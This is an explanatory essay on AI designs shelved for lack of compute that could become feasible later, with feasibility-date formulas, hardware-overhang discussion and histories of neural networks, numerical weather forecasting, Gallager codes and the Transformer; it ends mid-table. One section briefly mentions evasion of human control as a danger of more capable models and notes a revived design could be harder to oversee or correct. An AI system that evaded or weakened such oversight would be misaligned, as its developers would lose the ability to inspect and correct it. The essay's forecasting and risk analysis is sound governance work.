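# AI Designs That Become Dangerous When Computing Power Catches Up

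## What it means for an AI design to wait for compute

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes describe a method years before anyone can afford the computing power to run it. Readers conclude that it needs far too much computation, and the field moves on. Computers then get cheaper, but it is nobody's job to check whether the method has become affordable. Most methods shelved this way are probably useless or harmless, but a few could matter a great deal if someone revived them, and governments and laboratories would want to know about those beforehand.

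A dormant design is a published or recorded design, algorithm or specification that nobody uses because it needs an input that is missing or too expensive. That input is usually compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

### Training, running and the FLOP

Engineers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures how fast a chip works.)

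A language model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, a developer repeatedly feeds it text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Running the model, also called inference, means using the trained parameters to produce an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has to produce a lot of answers.

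Training compute has grown fast. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts the total at about 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These figures rest on estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). When developers do not report their compute, Epoch estimates it from the hardware and training time, from the cost, or from the model's test scores, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains.

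The largest AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs of billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about four months to perform 10^27 FLOP. A design that needed 10^30 FLOP would take the same machine more than 300 years.

Some designs take little compute to train but a great deal to run, for instance because they search through millions of candidate answers before settling on one. A compute requirement is therefore incomplete without saying whether it covers training or running, and what level of performance that compute achieves. One common measure of performance is pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a gauge of how well a raw language model compresses the information in text. Loss is convenient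 because it is a single number, but it leaves out a lot. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

### Why a design goes unused

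The 10^30 FLOP design is dormant simply because there is too little compute. Other designs need a component that is missing, and more of the same hardware doesn't help. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of algorithms that may be impossible to run without large-memory chips, however many older machines the world has. An algorithm written for a quantum computer also has to wait until somebody builds a good enough one.

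A design may also lack the data it needs. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross dated the ingredients of six famous AI successes. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, its planning algorithm was fourteen years old and its collection of grandmaster games was six. Google's 2014 image classifier used a variant of a twenty-five-year-old method and a set of labelled pictures that had been available for four years. Across the six, the algorithm was about eighteen years old on average and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that data may have been the limiting factor. This inference is weak because he chose the cases for their publicity, and because computers got faster between each algorithm's invention and its success, so it is unclear from the gaps whether data or compute was in short supply.

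Some designs have everything they need except someone who wants to try them. An old judgment that a design is too expensive can be enough to cause this, because by the time the compute is affordable, the people who cared have moved to a rival method. Pilz and colleagues mention an opposing effect, in which people may try many more things with a capability once individuals and small research groups can afford it, because these groups have broader interests than companies do.

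One design can suffer from several of these shortages at once, and arithmetic can put a date only on the shortage of compute.

### The feasibility date

The feasibility date is the date on which the compute an actor can pay for reaches the compute a design requires. Let R0 be the design's requirement today and A0 the actor's affordable compute today. Suppose that better methods divide the requirement by a factor a each year, and that affordable compute grows by a factor h each year. After t years the design needs R0/a^t and the actor can afford A0 × h^t. Setting the two equal gives (a·h)^t = R0/A0, and so

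t = ln(R0/A0) / ln(a·h)

If the design needs 10^30 FLOP and a company can afford 10^27, about what was used to train GPT-6 Astra, the gap is a factor of 1,000. With h = 4, and with researchers still improving the method so that a = 3, the wait is 6.91/2.48, or about 2.8 years. But people do not usually improve a method they have shelved, and with a = 1 the wait is 6.91/1.39, or about 5.0 years.

Borrowing a value of *a* from heavily used methods would be a mistake, because studies of algorithmic improvement tend to follow problems that many people work on. For example, MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes a team that reconstructed the history of 113 families of algorithms, all for problems that textbooks had identified as the most important. However, *a* may not stay at 1 once somebody resumes work on the design. If a few months of new work cut the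 compute requirement tenfold, the company's date would come 1.7 years earlier, so five years is better treated as a late estimate than a central one.

By the same calculation, an estimate of R0 that is wrong by a factor of ten also shifts the date by only 1.7 years, so a rough figure is good enough to decide when to look again.

The growth factor h = 4 is slightly cautious. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range of 4× to 6×, and it finds 4.4× for AI models since 2010. Most of this growth comes from higher spending, though. Training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen only 1.49× a year since 2023. If the company stopped raising its budget and only bought better chips, h would fall to 1.49 and the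 wait at a = 1 would grow from five years to seventeen. Epoch AI thinks the trends will probably continue through 2030, which covers most but not all of the five years.

A0 is also hard to infer from the models a company releases. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company may well be capable of a much bigger run than any it has done. But it cannot put all its chips into one run, since developers split their compute among research, training and inference, the three uses that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to estimate.

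Sometimes R0 itself is so uncertain that a single date would be misleading. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates when hardware would match the human brain's rate of computation at a similar cost. Nobody knows how many computations a brain performs, so the paper gives probabilities: 30% that it had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040, and 25% that it would happen later. A forecast for a vaguely specified AI design would also have to give probabilities for a range of dates.

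### Different actors, different dates

The date a design becomes feasible depends on who might want to build it. The table keeps the requirement at 10^30 FLOP and uses invented budgets for illustration. The individual's 10^21 FLOP would have cost about $46,000 at the price OpenAI paid to train GPT-3 in 2020 (at least $4.6 million for about 10^23 FLOP), and chips have become cheaper since. The individual's spending stays flat, so h depends only on how fast chips improve.

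| Actor | A0 (FLOP) | h | Wait if a = 3 | Wait if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that pools its companies' machines | 10^28 | 4 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Company | 10^27 | 4 | 2.8 years | 5.0 years |
| Individual | 10^21 | 1.49 | 14 years | 52 years |

Better methods make much more difference to the individual than to the company, because the individual has so few other advantages. Pilz and colleagues describe the same process in a general model, where large investors reach a given capability first, then smaller firms, and eventually individuals, as the price of a given performance falls. The price can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so someone with a fixed budget could afford about 3.8 times as much of this training each year.

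A company can have enough compute for a dangerous design before a state does. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times in August 2026 that US companies control about 80% of the computing power behind AI, and that by outside estimates China's companies together own only about a quarter as many AI chips as Google. A state with a quarter of a company's compute, growing equally fast, would have enough for the design a year after the company if a = 1, and about seven months after it if a = 3.

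### Hardware overhang

With a dormant design, the method exists but the hardware is not yet powerful enough. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for the reverse situation, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The worry is that a great number of such systems could then appear as soon as the first one does, whereas a system whose software came before cheap hardware would start out expensive and rare. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the idea in terms of the method, as new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

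Chess provides a measured example. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. In that sense, people already had the hardware to beat him but lacked the program. The post also includes a guess that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. One board game is weak evidence for such a broad forecast, and chess programs built on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, did worse on slow machines than classical programs did.

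A dormant design can turn into an overhang if its feasibility date passes and nobody notices. Affordable compute keeps growing, and after n years it is (a·h)^n times the requirement. In the company's case, with a = 1, someone who rediscovered the design three years late would have 64 times the compute it needs. They could immediately train a much larger version, or dozens of variants at once.

Training also leaves spare computing power, because the machines that trained a system are then free to run large numbers of copies of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises this point in reply to people who cite overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. It also applies to a revived design. Even if training takes all of a company's computing power, the company could soon run many copies of the first finished model.

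### When a revival would be dangerous

A design that becomes feasible to run may still be harmless. Someone may run a shelved method and find that it does not work, or that it works no better than what they already had. More compute can also make little difference when existing programs already do the task well. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so reviving an old, compute-heavy digit reader would change very little.

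The clearest danger is a new capability. Pilz and colleagues list automated cyberattacks, help with designing biological weapons and the evasion of human control among the dangers of more capable models. They expect most of these to appear first in large general-purpose models, but allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year and less than the individual in the table can afford today. Similar tools could help people make biological weapons, and a review limited to very large designs would miss them.

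A revived design can also do harm by spreading a capability that a few large companies already have. How much harm depends partly on how long those companies and governments have to prepare defences. The table gives a rough idea of that interval, which is 47 years between company and individual if a = 1 but only 11 if a = 3. If the company publishes its trained parameters, or a thief copies them, the interval almost disappears, because other people then need only enough compute to run the model. Even without a leak, the richest actor is first only if it is interested in the design. Large laboratories are by definition not pursuing a shelved design, so a small group with unusual interests could build it before they do, and there would then be no early warning from a large laboratory building it earlier.

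Loss of oversight is harder to detect from performance measurements. A revived design might add no new capabilities and give no one new access to existing ones, yet still make it harder for its developers to see what the system is doing or to correct it. Someone would have to read the design to notice this, because pretraining loss would not reveal it. Two models can predict text equally well even when one is far easier to check than the other.

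## Neural networks and two other methods revived by faster computers

Neural networks are the best-documented example of a method that had to wait for better computers. Researchers had the main parts by 1989, but most of the field lost interest over the next two decades. In 2012, a much larger version beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs. Faster hardware, the usual explanation, was only part of the reason, and someone who tracked only the price of computation would have missed other things the method needed.

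### From the perceptron to the cheque reader

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights are the network's parameters. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of 1958 computed a network with a single layer, which can learn only simple distinctions and cannot learn to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody in the 1960s had an efficient algorithm for training them. Changing a weight in the middle of such a network has complicated effects on the output, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains. A faster computer would not have overcome the perceptron's limits in 1965 without a better training algorithm.

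David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the backpropagation algorithm in 1986. It starts from the error in the network's output and calculates, for each weight in the last layer, whether raising it would make the error larger or smaller. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input. Then it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Others had found the idea earlier, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first version to 1963.

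Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined backpropagation with a convolutional design, in which a small set of weights slides across the image to detect the same feature at every position. This needs far fewer parameters than connecting every neuron to every pixel. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate on handwritten postal codes, with about 9% of the digits left unclassified. A related network the group published that year had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 tiny images in three days on a workstation. Banks were using the technology to process cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

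Neural networks did badly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of separating classes. In a prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton recall that most vision researchers thought people had to design a vision system carefully by hand. Many researchers also concluded that a deep network, one with many layers, was too hard to train from random starting weights. The three say this was wrong, and that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation.

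### Graphics chips

The computing power came from chips made for video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains many small processors that draw different parts of a picture at the same time. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work can also be split into pieces that a chip does at the same time. But until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to express the problem as a series of graphics operations. Two teams did this for neural networks in 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

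Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on a GTX 280, a graphics card sold to gamers. The card was up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor, and cut the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. They compared this network with published ones that had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. The speedup depended heavily on the network's design, and the card was only about ten times faster for networks in which each neuron took input from a single patch of the image.

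It was still unclear whether ordinary deep networks worked. The signal that backpropagation sends back through the layers tends to shrink exponentially, so the early layers barely learn, and researchers had invented elaborate ways around this. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether the plain method failed or just needed more training time. They trained networks with standard backpropagation, without convolution or special preparation of the layers, on one GTX 280 GPU for up to 114.5 hours. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The GPU did the main calculations 40 times faster than the computer's own processor, which would have needed about 190 days for the longest run.

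This result is the clearest evidence that hardware was the obstacle, because the algorithm and the 60,000 training images were both old, but it has two weaknesses. The team slightly deformed the images before every pass, so the network rarely saw the same one twice, which made up for a shortage of data. The improvement over the best earlier error rate, 0.39%, was also only four digits in 10,000. Still, a plain network with one hidden layer had made twice as many errors in 2003, and the old method evidently did work when there was enough computing power to train a big enough network.

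### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009. The annual contest based on it used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a program's answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 the Toronto entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

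The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network scored 18.2%, so about three of the eleven points came from averaging and extra data. Each of the standard networks took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards.

AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. One that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results.

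### Sixteen thousand cores against twelve GPUs

Google had meanwhile tried to overcome the hardware problem by using more machines. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011; presented at a conference in 2012) describes a network that trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. It learned from 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its neurons responded to faces and could distinguish them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Another responded to cats, for which the experiment became famous.

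A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result with three machines. Hooker understates the equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs. Each machine had four GPUs and two quad-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 cores, which was still a large reduction from the year before.

| Network | Hardware | Training time | Parameters | Result |
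|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's group, 1989 | One workstation | 3 days | 9,760 | 5% error, postal digits |
| Cireşan and colleagues | One GTX 280 | 4.8 days | 12 million | 0.35% error, MNIST digits |
| Le and colleagues | 16,000 processor cores | 3 days | 1 billion | 81.7% accuracy, faces |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues | Two GTX 580s | 5–6 days | 60 million | 18.2% error, ImageNet (one network) |
| Coates and colleagues | Twelve GTX 680s | About 2 days | 1.8 billion | 88.2% accuracy, faces |

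The training times hardly change over 24 years. Researchers seem to have chosen the largest network they could train in less than a week, so the sizes in the table reflect the computing power available at the time rather than the least compute each result required.

Better chips accounted for only part of the saving between 2012 and 2013, so a forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed the rest. Copying a network's parameters between machines over an ordinary connection took at least eight seconds, while the GPUs finished their share of the work in milliseconds, so the team bought much faster connections. Their first GPU program also ran at less than a third of the chips' potential speed, and to make it efficient they had to rearrange the network into blocks of neurons that shared the same inputs.

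### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, explained this history as a "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. In her account, deep networks lost for decades. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory, which suits most software but makes large matrix multiplications slow. Essays from the early 1980s had already argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Some companies and laboratories built special hardware in the 1980s and 1990s, but much of it favoured logic-based AI, and the neural chips had too few buyers to pay for redesigns. GPUs did not have this problem because sales to gamers funded their development.

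Hooker also blames software, because the favourite AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Others who worked through the period agree that tools in general were important. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software greatly influenced the field, and Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credits specialised hardware and open-source software.

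The argument explains the delay fairly well, and the digit experiment of 2010 directly supports it. However, unsuitable hardware made deep networks expensive, but not impossible. AlexNet used about 11 GPU-days. At the 40-fold speedup that Cireşan's team measured, one ordinary processor would have needed well over a year, but a company with 1,000 machines could have divided the work among them, as Google did for its own network. GPUs mattered most for groups without such a cluster. They let two graduate students and their professor train a network that only a very rich company could otherwise have trained.

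The other half of Hooker's definition, that the winner need not be the better idea, is much harder to test. Computer Architecture Today, a blog about chip design, sets out the opposing view that deep learning won on merit because it improves so much with more data and computation. It also raises the worry that nobody would notice a better method if it ran badly on today's chips. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. The slowness does not show that capsule networks would have won on other chips, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. Still, for tracking dormant designs, a compute requirement in FLOP can be badly misleading if the design cannot use the kind of chip that has become cheap.

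### How much was hardware?

ImageNet was as unlikely a project as CUDA. Before it, labelled image collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures. Li's team calculated that Princeton students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the millions she wanted. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people for small online tasks, cut that to two years, with three people checking each image.

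AlexNet needed ImageNet's labelled images. Even with 1.2 million of them, it tended to overfit, memorising its training examples and doing poorly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they would have had to use much smaller networks if they had not added shifted and mirrored copies of the images. A team with the same GPUs and only 9,000 pictures, the size of Li's earlier dataset, would probably have failed. In an epilogue written years later, the AlexNet team calls ImageNet the essential missing ingredient.

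But the labels alone did little to reduce errors. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best method published on the same test before AlexNet reached 25.7%. Both relied on hand-designed features. Two years of work on that approach had lowered the error rate by two and a half points. AlexNet, a large neural network, lowered it by nearly nine more, to 17.0%, using the same contest data.

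Training methods contributed as well. AlexNet's neurons used a simpler response function, which passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a small trial, a network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional function, the same speedup a computer six times faster would have given. Dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers at each step so that they cannot depend too much on each other, reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

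A programmer who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022 separated some of these effects. The rebuilt network trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times faster than the original, and misread 4.1% of the test digits. Modern training methods, including dropout, cut the error to 1.6% without enlarging the network. The old methods with seven times as many training images gave 2.7%, and combining both changes gave 1.25%. The modern methods would have lengthened the original training from three days to about twelve, which was still feasible in 1989. So for this small problem, much of the improvement required better methods, not better computers. Further improvement would have required a larger network, and therefore a better computer.

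Hardware cannot sensibly be assigned a percentage of the credit, because AlexNet would have failed if any of the three had been missing. Timing does not separate their effects either, since CUDA and ImageNet arrived only two years apart. Hardware was necessary but not sufficient for recognizing photographs, though it came closer to being sufficient for handwritten digits.

### What an observer could have known in 2002

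Ten years before AlexNet, an observer could have seen that convolutional networks were reading cheques commercially and that researchers had been asking for parallel hardware for twenty years. The growth of computing power was also predictable. Cireşan and colleagues put it at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade for a given price.

The design's compute requirement was unpredictable because nobody knew that 60 million parameters and a million photographs would be enough. An observer therefore had no figure to compare with the affordable compute. Mechanical Turk, which was later used to label the photographs, did not exist yet. At best, the observer could have listed conditions for reassessing the design, such as cheap parallel chips or a labelled collection of a million images.

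The signs were much clearer by 2009. That year, Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. Deep networks also won three handwriting contests with secret test sets, according to the timeline in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). These were LSTMs, which keep a memory as they read a sequence. A review every two years would have given two or three years' notice, but only if the reviewers had chosen the right indicators. Some would have misled them. For example, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and the second ImageNet contest attracted fewer entries than the first and its results were barely better.

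### Richardson's weather forecast

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a complete method for calculating the weather in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He divided the atmosphere into columns and used the equations of physics to work out how pressure, wind, temperature and moisture in each would change over the next few hours. Unusually, he also estimated how much computation his method required. If columns 200 kilometres wide covered the globe, except for the parts of the tropics where the weather hardly varies, 64,000 people would have to calculate continuously just to keep up with the weather.

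Richardson's one trial forecast took him nearly six weeks. It covered six hours on 20 May 1910 over central Europe, and predicted that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of the total weight of the air. The real pressure hardly changed. More human computers would only have reached the same wrong answer sooner, because the error came from the starting data. Small mismatches between the measured winds and pressures set off large, fast waves in the calculation that the real atmosphere did not contain. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the forecast by computer, smoothed the starting data to remove these waves, and got a change of less than one hectopascal.

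Richardson's estimate of 64,000 people was also too low. In 1928 the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that errors in such calculations can grow without limit if the time step is too long for the grid spacing. The fastest waves in Richardson's equations travel at about 300 metres a second and cross a 200-kilometre column in 11 minutes, but he had assumed steps of three hours. With steps about sixteen times shorter, he would have needed about a million people.

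In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann ran successful forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They used a much simpler equation than Richardson's, one that describes only the large-scale flow halfway up the atmosphere. Leaving out the fast waves made long time steps safe and removed the problem with the starting data. A 24-hour forecast for North America took about 24 hours. Richardson's fuller equations came into routine use only in the 1960s, when computers were fast enough for short steps and meteorologists had learned to prepare the data.

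An observer in 1940 could have seen that most of the theory was in place. The rule about time steps was twelve years old, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby had published the essentials of the simpler equation in 1939. Weather balloons were already radioing back measurements from the upper air. But there were hardly any electronic computers, so there was no trend in electronic computing to extrapolate. Anyone who projected from the speed of people with desk calculators would have concluded that the forecast would never be practical, and would have been proved wrong within ten years.

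### Gallager's codes

Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes are a better example of a design that only needed faster computers. Radio links and cables corrupt some of the bits they carry, so a sender adds extra bits that let the receiver find and repair the errors. In his 1960 MIT doctoral thesis and a 1963 book, Gallager proposed codes built from many small checks. Each check requires a handful of bits to contain an even number of ones, and each bit takes part in only a few checks.

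The receiver starts with a probability that each bit is a one, based on the noisy signal. For each check, it then estimates each bit from the probabilities of the check's other bits. It combines the estimates for each bit with the original signal and repeats the process until all the checks are satisfied. This works extremely well for long messages, but it took too much calculation for the receivers of the 1960s. Engineers adopted other codes, and the field forgot Gallager's, apart from a few papers such as Michael Tanner's 1981 generalisation.

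In 1993 a French group presented turbo codes, which also decode by repeatedly exchanging probabilities and came surprisingly close to the theoretical limit for a noisy channel. A few years later David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed that they performed about as well. Other researchers soon improved Gallager's codes by letting some bits take part in more checks than others. These codes have been part of the Wi-Fi standard since 2009, and 5G phones use them for data.

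An observer in 1985 could have calculated from published information when Gallager's codes would become practical. If each bit takes part in three checks and the decoder runs for 50 rounds, it passes about 300 messages per bit, which might take 1,500 operations. A minicomputer of the late 1970s performed about a million operations a second, so it could have decoded several hundred bits a second. That is too slow for a telephone network but fast enough for a slow link to a distant space probe. Wi-Fi, at 100 million bits a second, needs over 10^11 operations a second, which required specialised chips. By this rough estimate, the codes became practical for some uses a decade or more before anyone took them up again. Nobody had a reason to redo the calculation, since the existing codes were good enough for most purposes and Gallager's had a reputation for being impractical.

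A regular review would have helped most in this case. It would have helped less with neural networks, because nobody knew how much computing power they needed, and hardly at all with Richardson's forecast, because nobody could have predicted the electronic computer.

### The ideas that never came back

All three of these methods are famous because they were revived. Few people write about methods that were abandoned for good, so these cases can't show how often revivals happen. Suppose that researchers set aside 1,000 methods because they needed too much computing power, and three eventually succeeded. Someone who studied those three would find that each had a serious published theory and a complaint about slow computers. Hundreds of the other 997 may have had the same, in which case a warning based on those features would nearly always be false.

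Some methods are known to have failed despite more computing power, which provides a little evidence. Logic-based AI has had much faster computers since the 1980s, yet Hooker judged in 2020 that it had still not succeeded. The Google experiment with unlabelled video is a smaller example. When Coates and colleagues enlarged that kind of network to 11 billion parameters, its best face-detecting neuron did slightly worse than the one in their 1.8-billion-parameter version, and they concluded they had not yet found a design that made good use of the extra size. In 2011, researchers who expected such networks to improve with scale had about as much reason for hope as those who worked on AlexNet.

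The successes also look simpler in hindsight than they were. The researchers behind AlexNet and the ENIAC forecast had more computing power than LeCun and Richardson, but somebody also changed the method in both cases. Of these three cases, Gallager's codes are the only clear example of the same design succeeding later. Searching citation records for papers that were ignored for decades and then rediscovered also relies on hindsight, because it leaves out the papers that nobody rediscovered. To estimate the odds that a neglected design will later succeed, someone would have to list the candidates before knowing the results, and then count the failures too.

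## The Transformer and advantages that appear only at large scale

Researchers could avoid relying on hindsight by building a small version of each neglected design and dropping the ones that do badly. This works only if designs keep roughly the same ranking as they grow. The best evidence on this comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because researchers have since compared it with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes.

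Google researchers introduced the Transformer in June 2017, and *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) already describes it as the state of the art for many language tasks. It had also become the most common choice for machine translation, according to *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021). Because the Transformer was never dormant, its history can't show how people overlook a shelved design, but it is a good test of how much of a design's eventual advantage a small trial reveals.

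### Reading in order and reading all at once

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its memory is a fixed number of values, which it recalculates at each step from the old values and the new token. Information from the start of a long document has to last through hundreds of these updates. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested LSTM language models with the earlier text cut off, and found that they make effective use of only about the last 200 tokens.

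The updates also have to happen in order. The memory after token 500 depends on the memory after token 499, so a chip with thousands of processors cannot start on the end of a document before it has processed the beginning. Backpropagation has to follow the same chain in reverse. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Developers can train on many documents at once, but only as many as fit in the chips' memory.

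A Transformer has no running memory. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In a language model, it compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to average the values. This operation is called attention, and it lets a verb draw directly on its subject however many words lie between them. During training the whole text is already known, so a GPU can make the comparisons for every token at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. (When the finished model writes, it still produces one token after another.)

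The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, pointed out that attention still takes less arithmetic than an LSTM-style layer when the text has fewer tokens than the model uses numbers to represent each token. The paper's smaller model used 512 numbers per token, and few sentences have that many tokens.

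"Attention Is All You Need" reported the first Transformer results, which were mostly good. The smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, using about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. On English-to-German translation, it scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system scored 26.4 and used 23 times as much compute. On English-to-French, the smaller model scored 38.1, worse than every earlier system in the comparison, though those used at least 30 times as much compute. The larger model, which used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, beat all the earlier systems on both language pairs. Someone who looked only at the smaller model's French score, and ignored how little compute it used, could easily have lost interest.

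### Compute-equivalent gain

A fair comparison has to take the cost into account. Let A be an old training method and B a new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) such that

B with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C.

If f(10^18) = 5, the new method needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP to match the old one at 10^18. A value below 1 means the new method is worse. The single numbers people often quote for improvements, such as "twice as efficient", are enough only if f is the same for every C. When f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a single number describes only one size of training run.

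The group, most of whom work at MIT, fitted curves to the losses of both designs. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they put that floor at 1.9. Above the floor, the LSTM's loss was about 39.7 × C^−0.067 and the Transformer's about 86.2 × C^−0.093. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives approximately

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

so the Transformer's gain doubles whenever compute grows about twelvefold. The formula falls below 1 at around 10^13 FLOP, where the LSTM would be the better choice. The fits only start at 10^16 FLOP, so the exact crossing point means little, but it shows how a design that improves faster can start out behind.

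### Looking for a factor of 22,000

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used ablation. They swapped individual components of a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a reasonable range. A better method for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44.

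All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a factor of 7.9. The group estimated from other researchers' papers that the innovations they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, then, the tested and untested innovations combined could account for a factor of less than 100, out of the total of 22,000.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They used the same web text for both and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) separately for each. The gap between the designs widened as the target got harder.

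| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
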